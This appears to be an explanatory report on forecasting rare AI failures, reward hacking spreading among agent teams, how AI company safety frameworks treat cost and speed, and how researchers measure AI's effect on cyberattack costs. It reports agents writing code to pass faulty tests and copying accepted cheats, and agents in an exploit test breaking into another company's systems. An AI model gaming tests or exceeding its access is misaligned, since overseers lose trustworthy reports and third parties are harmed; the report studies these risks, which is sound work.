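*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate risks that a small test is unlikely to reveal directly. A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt it usually handles safely may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure that chance for each test prompt instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. They either run the prompt many times or calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

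Most of the danger usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high chances, so the method looks only at the ten highest. It then estimates how high the worst chance would be among many more prompts. To see how, write each chance as 10 to the power of −d, so that one in 10,000 has a d of 4 and one in 1,000 has a d of 3. The method assumes that d shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

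| Prompts | d for the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |

These numbers are invented. The real method fits a line through the ten highest chances, using a scale on which this pattern is straight.

The researchers tested the method on prompts, written by another model, that requested dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast that is too low could falsely reassure a developer. For the worst prompt, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

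An estimate within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to worry, but not for counting victims. The largest set of prompts in these experiments was also at most a thousand times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 tests to 10 million actions a day is a 10,000-fold increase. More importantly, the method depends on later prompts resembling the test prompts, and people who want to misuse a model will change their prompts when the first ones fail. A fault like Knight's is even harder to forecast this way, because tests on the seven correctly updated servers would not have revealed it.

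*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how often models fail when they get the same prompt many times. It tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on about 90 prompts covering safety and security risks. With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With up to 100 answers per prompt, all four models failed some of the time, and each got through fewer prompts without a failure.

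Some of that decline is automatic, because a prompt with a small chance of failing is more likely to fail at least once in 100 answers than in three, even though the model is no less safe. The failure rates are more informative. When only harmful answers counted as failures, the small open-weight model Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. When gibberish and answers that should have been refusals also counted, the rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Gemma was about four times as likely to fail under the first definition and two and a half times as likely under the second.

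These rates apply to risky requests, not ordinary use, and the models were well behind the best of 2026. The rates are thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000. Even the 9,000 answers Broadwater collected from each of these two models at the main setting would have only about a 9% chance of revealing a fault that rare.

### Copies have the same faults

Broadwater treats each answer as independent but calls this an approximation. The approximation is poor when many copies of a model work on similar tasks, because a situation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. A hundred clerks make different mistakes, and some of them may notice a colleague's. Robodebt applied one rule to everybody, so it repeatedly made the same mistake about people with irregular work.

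Shared faults don't change the average number of faults, but they make the daily number vary much more. Suppose an unusual situation arises on one day in 1,000, and on that day 1% of a model's actions go wrong. The average fault rate is 1 in 100,000. If the model takes 10 million actions a day, there are no faults on 999 days and 100,000 on the other one. The developer could watch the model for a year and see no faults, and the staff who handle complaints would be unprepared when the faults came.

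### Agents that copy each other's cheating

One agent's fault can also make the same fault more likely in others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a particular test. An agent could submit a correct program that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

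Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, labeled accepted if they had passed the tests and rejected if not. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

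In a team of 16 agents that each have a 7% chance of cheating, about one will cheat on average, and there is a 69% chance that at least one does. If 94% of the others copy an accepted cheat when they see one, the average in the next round is about ten. Someone who had tested the agents one at a time would have expected about one. This calculation combines rates from different experiments, so it is only an illustration.

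Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbors without labels. The share of agents that cheated grew by about 40% a round, from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

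Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat in the record as both permission to cheat and a method, since it contains working code for a test that no honest program can pass. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, they copied it much more often when it was labeled accepted, but many still copied it when it was labeled rejected. In one experiment, the reviewer was another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the cheaters, and it still approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

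The problems were artificial, since each contained a test that only a cheat could pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. It is too early to rank developers, though, because in an experiment by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

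Warnings worked best before the cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already called it accepted. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line added to the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many cheats from being labeled accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

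## How AI safety frameworks treat scale, speed and cost, 2023 to 2026

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks promising stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer requires extra safeguards. Because they focus on ability, the frameworks can miss efficiency gains. Scale and cost count toward some thresholds in the 2025 and 2026 versions, but a model that only became cheaper or faster would usually not get a new assessment.

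These choices also affect the law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California law and its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When releasing it in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

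### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three areas where AI could lead to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking an area is that the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021. This includes harm that was impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Suppose an attack on thousands of hospitals would have cost $1 billion in expert labor in 2021, and an AI model cuts that to $10 million. The harm could count as new even though every step of the attack is old.

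OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for each risk area. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing way of causing severe harm, and Critical if it creates a qualitatively new way. In cybersecurity, High means that the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful to attackers. OpenAI worries that such a model would multiply existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A model can therefore reach High in cybersecurity just by letting attackers do more of what they already do. For biological and chemical weapons, High is closer to giving people a new ability, because it means helping novices make known threats.

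OpenAI is right to ask about bottlenecks, but both of its examples are about technical work. A model could meet them and still do little for a gang like Storm's, which was short of customers. Conversely, a model that made it much cheaper to talk victims out of their money might remove the real bottleneck for some criminals without reaching the High threshold. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside this framework because it does not think the risk fits its definition of severe harm.

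That definition also excludes most growth in ordinary crime. Victims reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, and the total would have to grow about twelvefold to reach even $200 billion a year. AI could double those losses without causing "severe" harm. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms, but the framework's thresholds don't govern them.

The framework also gives few numbers. Safeguards for a High model have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially for cyber, and criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally setting no level of assurance. If nobody has written down how much risk is acceptable, it is hard to show that an efficiency gain, such as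 a price cut, has pushed a model past the limit.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

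A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Neither condition includes price or speed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra took control far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating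 system, and in both it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

OpenAI described Astra as both more capable and "significantly more token efficient". The Critical finding is based on the greater capability. If Astra had only matched Sol's results with a tenth of the tokens, it would have been rated High, like Sol. The framework has no level between High and Critical, so a High model can become much cheaper to misuse without its rating changing.

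The safeguards for High would still apply, but they might have to withstand many more attempts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. That is a large improvement, but a tenfold price cut would more than cancel it for an attacker with a fixed budget. The money that paid for 100 requests to Sol, of which 41 got through, would pay for 1,000 to the cheaper model, of which 85 would get through at Astra's refusal rate. Real attackers would have less success because OpenAI also uses separate filters and looks for suspicious accounts.

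Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August 18, describes a two-week pause in part of its training. The pause followed an incident in which AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

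### Google's threshold and its rule for later versions

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Expected harm rises with the number of attacks, so a model could cross this threshold by becoming cheaper, without gaining any new ability. In a hypothetical case, a model leads to 1,000 extra attacks a year with an average loss of $10 million, which is $10 billion in expected harm. If attacks became ten times cheaper and money were the only limit on their number, there would be 10,000 a year and $100 billion in expected harm. Google doesn't say where "severe" begins, but if the line were at $50 billion, the price cut alone would put the model over it.

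Google fully assesses every new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if that version both has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance and, Google believes, could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Google judges whether performance has increased from characteristics such as the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, although the word "performance" could also include speed. A version with the same scores at a tenth of the price would probably not count as an increase. In the invented case, the harm would rise tenfold, but Google would never reach the second condition, which deals with risk, because the first would not be met.

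Google also monitors its models after release and can update its risk assessments when it learns of incidents. This could catch an efficiency gain that the other rules miss, but only after someone has used it.

Google's rule protects against small increases in ability that add up, because it compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the last one released. If five updates each raise a model's score by 10%, the score ends up 61% higher. A developer that reassesses after any rise of 30% or more would never reassess if it compared each version only with the one before. If it compared each version with the last one fully assessed, it would reassess at the third update, when the total rise reaches 33%. There is no equivalent comparison for a series of price cuts.

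In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control. None covers cyberattacks, the category where an increase in ordinary crime would most likely belong.

### Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. None is for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking capabilities. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems.

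Anthropic still has safeguards against cyberattacks. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and that security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. Without a threshold, though, outsiders can't tell from the policy what would make Anthropic strengthen these safeguards or let it relax them.

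Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis for a new model if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed. A version that is merely cheaper would not qualify. But Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all of its publicly available models, whether or not anything about them has changed. Its framework is the only one of the three that sets a fixed schedule for reviewing every released model, which can reveal gradual changes that no single release would.

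The schedule is slow compared with the fall in prices. A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a change just after that date might not be reported for about seven months. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI estimated, the price of a given result would fall by a factor of about four and a half over those seven months. The reports need only cover the dangers behind the four thresholds, so Anthropic can choose whether to include cyberattacks.

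An older version of the policy counted improvements in algorithmic efficiency. From October 2024, Anthropic carried out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. Doubling both would have been enough. The rule treated better algorithms as a sign that the next model might be more capable, and it did not address the cost of running an existing model. The current policy no longer includes this rule.

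### Where cost is part of the definition

Google and Anthropic both include cost in their thresholds for automating AI research. Google's highest level is reached when a model can do the work of any of its AI capabilities teams "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Anthropic's threshold includes a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

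Under these definitions, a price cut can trigger safeguards even if the model's abilities don't change. If Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do all their work for $8 billion would be below Anthropic's threshold, but the same model at $4 billion would be above it. Google's threshold would require a price closer to $1 billion.

Like an AI that can replace a researcher, an AI that can replace a hacker matters more when it costs less than the person it replaces. Companies know what their own researchers cost, but they can only estimate what criminals pay.

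Thresholds for AI self-improvement also take speed into account. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic notes that making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the pace, because research has other bottlenecks. In July 2026 it clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. It measures the overall pace rather than AI's contribution because it is looking for the start of runaway improvement.

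No company applies this kind of measurement to attacks. A comparable cyber threshold might be a doubling of successful break-ins, with AI as a plausible cause. That would be harder to apply, because a company can observe its own research but sees only a small part of what criminals do.

### When only the price or the speed changes

A company could take a model it has already assessed and offer it at a tenth of the price or three times the speed, changing nothing else.

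| Developer | Main reasons to look at a later version again | If only price or speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A significant rise in ability, or a change in how people can use the model that makes earlier reports out of date | Probably no new assessment |
| Google | A rise in ability that could undermine the earlier judgment about risk | Probably no new full assessment |
| Anthropic | A significant rise in ability, or the next regular report | No separate analysis, but the next report covers the model |

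OpenAI has the most room to decide otherwise. Its examples of changed conditions are letting customers retrain a model, releasing the model's parameters, and adding significant new features. A tenfold price cut is not on the list, but the safety group makes the final decision in unclear cases and could count it as a changed condition.

OpenAI mentions two common ways to make a model cheaper. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory. If the original model was below High, the cheaper version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable.

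This exemption usually makes sense, because a compressed model tends to be slightly worse than the original. But it fits poorly with OpenAI's definition of High. For example, OpenAI might decide that a model has not removed the bottleneck because, although it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended company, each attack costs $100,000. A distilled version that does the same for $1,000 might remove the bottleneck, so it would need to be reassessed, but the exemption would cover it.

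Developers have good reasons not to reassess a model after every price cut. Prices change often, and thorough assessments take a long time. When Anthropic promised full testing every three months, its teams had to prioritize frequent testing over improving the tests, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) also records that under the old rule one set of evaluations finished three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. More frequent checks could easily have made both problems worse.

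A demanding first assessment also remains valid after some later price cuts. OpenAI tests its models at their most capable settings, with the best available supporting software and with refusals almost entirely removed. If a model can't complete an attack under those conditions, a lower price probably won't make the attack possible, unless a longer attempt or many more retries would succeed. But if the model can complete the attack, the test doesn't measure how many attackers could afford it.

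Speed can also weaken a safeguard directly. One argument OpenAI accepts for releasing a High model is that its monitors can catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. How much harm a user can do before being caught depends on how fast the model works.

In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its internal monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, a model can keep acting for an hour, and a version three times as fast can do three hours' worth of the slower version's work in that time. A response that took an hour would have come too late to stop the Slammer worm or Knight Capital's losses.

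These times applied to OpenAI's own research. For Astra's public release, OpenAI added monitors that can stop a suspicious action automatically, which avoids the delay. A developer that relies on people to respond should still check its response times whenever it makes a model faster, even if the model's test scores have not changed.

### Comparing a model with those already public

All three companies use fixed baselines for at least some thresholds. OpenAI compares help with biological weapons to the tools of 2021. Google compares misuse to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons cites the best AI models of 2023 as an example. Small improvements therefore add up when measured against those thresholds.

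But the comparison can shift when the companies decide whether their safeguards are good enough, because all three may then consider marginal risk. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

The case for this is strong. If anyone can download a model that writes working exploits, blocking the same help in another model mostly sends attackers to the download. The block also hinders defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work, and Anthropic's safeguards block most of it for ordinary customers. It would also be unfair to hold one company responsible for harm that its competitor's model made possible.

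Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still recommends strict standards for the whole industry, but no longer promises to follow all of them alone.

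The same reasoning can let risk build up in small steps. One company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second points to the first and releases a similar one, and a third points to both. The second and third may each be right that their release adds little risk. But if the first company later improves its safeguards or withdraws its model, the other two models still pose the danger, and neither company has promised to reconsider. This objection is weaker if the first model is open-weight, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

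Efficiency gains add another problem, because Google's comparison is between "similarly capable" models, regardless of price. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro solved the same set of tasks as Claude Opus 4.5 for about a forty-fifth of the cost. If the two were compared only on their ability to do those tasks, the cheaper model would appear to add nothing, even though an attacker with little money might be able to afford only that one.

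The companies have put some limits on the use of marginal risk. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor only after rigorously confirming that the competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition stops OpenAI from dropping to the competitor's level of protection, but OpenAI's minimum still depends on whichever company is least careful.

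If marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and an independent trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also state the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. This disclosure is more useful than the approvals as protection against risk that grows in small steps, because readers can see the total as well as the latest addition. It covers cyberattacks only if Anthropic chooses to include them.

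## Measuring how much an AI model cuts an attacker's costs, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity depends on whether a model removes bottlenecks, and Google's depends on how much additional harm the model leads to. To apply either threshold, a developer has to know which parts of an attack cost the most and how much the model reduces those costs, which a score on a hacking test doesn't show. Since 2025, researchers have published several ways to estimate the model's effect, some based on attackers' costs and others on the number of attacks and the damage they do.

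### The price of each phase

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in March 2025 that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could make it much cheaper to carry out the parts of an attack that take a lot of time, money and skill. They proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks, much as a consumer price index measures inflation by tracking the cost of a basket of ordinary goods, such as bread and fuel.

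The method has four stages:

1. Choose the attacks for the basket. Rodriguez and colleagues picked seven types, including phishing, malicious software and floods of traffic, after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the phases that take the most resources.
3. Choose tests of whether AI can do the work in those phases.
4. Run the tests on a model and combine the results into a score for how much it could lower attackers' costs.

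They plan to keep revising the basket as attackers change their methods. This keeps the basket realistic but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen exceptionally damaging attacks from 2010 onward, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear program and the WannaCry ransomware. Ten of Google's experts in offensive security estimated the days of work and other expenses each phase would require if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. Two experts estimated the costs of each of seven attacks. For each of the other six, one expert made the estimate and a second commented on it. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

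| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares exploits and other tools | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to hijacked machines | 6.4% | 3 |
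| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does other damage | 17.6% | 5 |

By this definition, an attack has two or three bottlenecks on average. But the step that limits the attack need not be expensive. Waiting for an employee to open an email, for example, costs almost nothing but can delay every later step.

### What the cost shares imply

The shares fit into the bottleneck formula for a price cut that applies to only part of an attack. If AI makes weaponization ten times cheaper and changes nothing else, the total cost falls to

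1 − 0.359 + 0.359/10 ≈ 0.68

of what it was. That is a cut of about a third, so the same budget pays for about one and a half times as many attacks.

If AI makes every phase except actions on objectives ten times cheaper, the total falls to

0.176 + 0.824/10 ≈ 0.26

and the same budget pays for about 3.9 times as many attacks. Even if the other six phases became free, it would pay for only 5.7 times as many.

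These results depend heavily on one attack, the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which spies broke into many organizations through a tampered update to the company's software. Without this case, the average share of actions on objectives drops from 17.6% to 11%, and their average cost drops from $525,000 to $16,500. The same budget would then pay for about five times as many attacks, instead of 3.9 times as many. The two averages imply that actions on objectives made up about 97% of the cost of the SolarWinds attack, so making everything else ten times cheaper would have saved the spies only about 3%.

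Lowering the cost of one phase also changes which phases count as bottlenecks. After weaponization becomes ten times cheaper, exploitation makes up 14.5% of the smaller total cost and delivery 12.3%. Both were previously below the 10% threshold, so a developer that kept testing only for the old bottlenecks would miss them.

The survey describes thirteen famous attacks, which are a poor guide to ordinary crime. Only a few experts estimated the cost of each attack, and they all worked for the same company. They estimated the cost of repeating attacks that had succeeded, but a real attacker also pays for failures and dead ends. A criminal who earns much less than $500,000 a year would spend a larger share of their costs on servers and stolen passwords, which AI may not make cheaper. None of the seven phases is specifically for turning stolen data into money, the part of the business that held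 spammers back.

### From test scores to savings

Rodriguez and colleagues tested only one model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11 of 50 challenges and just one of the 12 hardest. The researchers concluded that the AI of the time mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

The model was best at staying hidden, succeeding 40% of the time, compared with about 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues thought this skill would matter mostly during installation and command and control. Those two phases make up less than 10% of the average cost, so even automating them perfectly would save little money. It might still help the attacker a great deal, since a discovered break-in can waste everything spent on the earlier phases.

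Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, says Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google also tested it on 13 new challenges that were more realistic, each a complete attack with several stages, and it finished none of them. Google concluded that the model had passed an early-warning level but not the cyber threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that model's cyber abilities had improved. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again included an assessment against the threshold, along with tests by outside groups.

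Google wrote in the Gemini 3 Pro report that its cyber tests were meant to estimate how much a model reduces attackers' costs on average. But the results it published are counts of challenges solved, which are a poor measure of cost. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one worked. If an attempt costs $5, a challenge the model solves every time costs $5 per success and one it solves once in 200 attempts costs $1,000, but each counts as one solved challenge. This method is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a dangerous ability, but it can't show how many attackers could afford to use it.

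A model that scores zero out of 13 may still save attackers work. It gets no credit for completing four stages of an attack if it fails at the fifth, even though a person might then need to do only that last stage. The UK AI Security Institute captures this partial progress better by counting the steps a model completes in a simulated company network.

To connect ability with cost, Google also asked experts how much of each attack phase AI could foreseeably automate. If a phase costs $100,000 and AI can take over 60% of it, the attacker still pays $40,000 plus the cost of the model. This estimate is closer to what a threshold based on harm requires, but it covers only the cost of an attack. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that lower costs raise the risk of attacks on a greater scale. The size of that increase in scale depends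 on what attackers do with the savings.

### Estimating the number of attacks and the damage

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the harm itself with a risk model that multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For example, if 200 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage, the expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI lets each gang make 15 attempts and raises the chance of success to 6%, the expected harm rises 1.8-fold to $90 million, because there are 1.5 times as many attempts and each is 1.2 times as likely to succeed.

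The researchers took the starting values from police reports, security companies and past cases. To estimate the effect of AI, they used tasks from two public tests: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities that companies had paid outsiders to report. Experts imagined an AI model that could do a particular task and every easier one, then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had it, giving a best guess and a range. A computer then drew many random values from these ranges and multiplied them to show how uncertain the total is.

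Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the study's nine kinds of attack, ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then make them all again. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts.

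In the ransomware case, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. If the model's estimates of quantities were similarly low for the other eight kinds of attack, its estimates of harm from those attacks may be far too low.

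The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs who trick companies into paying false invoices. AI seemed to reduce the harm in two cases, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The language model's rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But the decrease was partly caused by the method. Suppose ransoms are $1 million in nine cases out of ten and $20 million in the tenth, for an average of $2.9 million. An estimator who writes "about $1 million" and gives a narrow range lowers the average by almost two thirds, even without assuming that AI has any effect. Murray and colleagues found that the language model's ranges were often too narrow in this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI reduces harm.

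The results also describe the AI of October 2025, which solved only about an eighth of the BountyBench tasks. Murray and colleagues' second set of estimates, for a model that could solve every task in both tests, showed much higher expected harm. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, Slater, a practitioner whose company offers automated security testing, says the public tests were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. His agents may have been stronger than most attackers' because his company had given them additional training. But once an AI model solves every task, a risk model based on those tasks can't reflect further improvement. Slater wants the next tests to measure how much effort or money an attack takes.

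### Whether faster attackers attack more

The human experts disagreed about whether AI would lead each ransomware group to make more attempts. Some pointed out that AI can speed up the technical work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, which takes the most time. Others doubted that the groups would want to attack much more often, because doing so would attract attention and increase their risk.

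Suppose a gang spends five weeks on each attack, three of them on technical work, and makes ten attacks in a 50-week year. If AI reduces the three weeks to almost nothing, the gang has time for about 25 attacks a year, an increase of 150%. But if it already limits itself to ten a year to avoid the police, it will still make ten, and may use the extra time to prepare them better or go after larger companies.

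The language model's answers mostly matched the doubters' view, based on the risk of getting caught, the need for more servers, and the time people would spend checking the AI's work. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of a change in harm in any of the nine cases. These answers are only a simulated opinion, though, and they don't fit every attacker. The criminal in Amazon's report who broke into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks apparently didn't limit their attempts.

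The experts also disagreed about whether AI would create new ransomware groups. A newcomer's main obstacle may be money or reputation rather than technical skill. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, required a deposit of one bitcoin from people who wanted to work with it, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they know the group's name. But some experts thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code that anyone can download, especially in countries where the police are weak.

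### What the measurements capture

Neither Google's method nor the risk model covers everything that affects how far an efficiency gain amplifies harm.

| Measure | Google's cost by phase | Risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success | Experts price a human attack, but test scores count challenges solved | Not an input |
| Elapsed time | A proposed measure, but not part of the published scores | Only through experts' estimates |
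| Parallel runs | A proposed measure of how easily AI repeats a task on many targets | Only through experts' estimates |
| Human work left over | Experts estimate how much of each phase AI could automate | Only through experts' estimates |
| Defenders' gains | Can compare defenses by the cost they add for attackers | Left out |
| Falling prices | No stated price cut that requires new tests | No effect unless test scores change |

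*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) comes closer to measuring cost per success. The study tests AI agents on attack and defense tasks and counts any run that exceeds its spending limit as a failure. On the defense tasks, the cost includes paid searches as well as tokens. Buying the ownership history of a web address costs $1.29, as much as 258 ordinary web searches, so an agent that uses few tokens can still be expensive. The totals exclude some computing equipment and the time analysts spend reviewing results.

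A spending limit makes the success rate depend on the price of tokens. Suppose three tasks would cost a model $4, $8 and $16, and the limit is $10. The model solves the first two. If token prices halve, the tasks cost $2, $4 and $8, and it solves all three. A tester can recalculate the cost of the finished runs from their token counts, but has to repeat the run that stopped at $10, because nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. The risk model doesn't account for price. Its inputs are test scores, so a model that solves the same tasks at a tenth of the price gets the same estimate of harm.

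An attack can also get faster without getting cheaper. Suppose a search takes 100 one-hour runs at $5 each. It costs $500 whether the attacker does the runs one after another, which takes more than four days, or all at once, which takes an hour. The time saved matters little if the system's owner never updates it, but a lot if the owner will install a patch tomorrow. Some of Murray and colleagues' experts thought speed would also help an intruder avoid getting caught, while others thought it mattered less against automated defenses.

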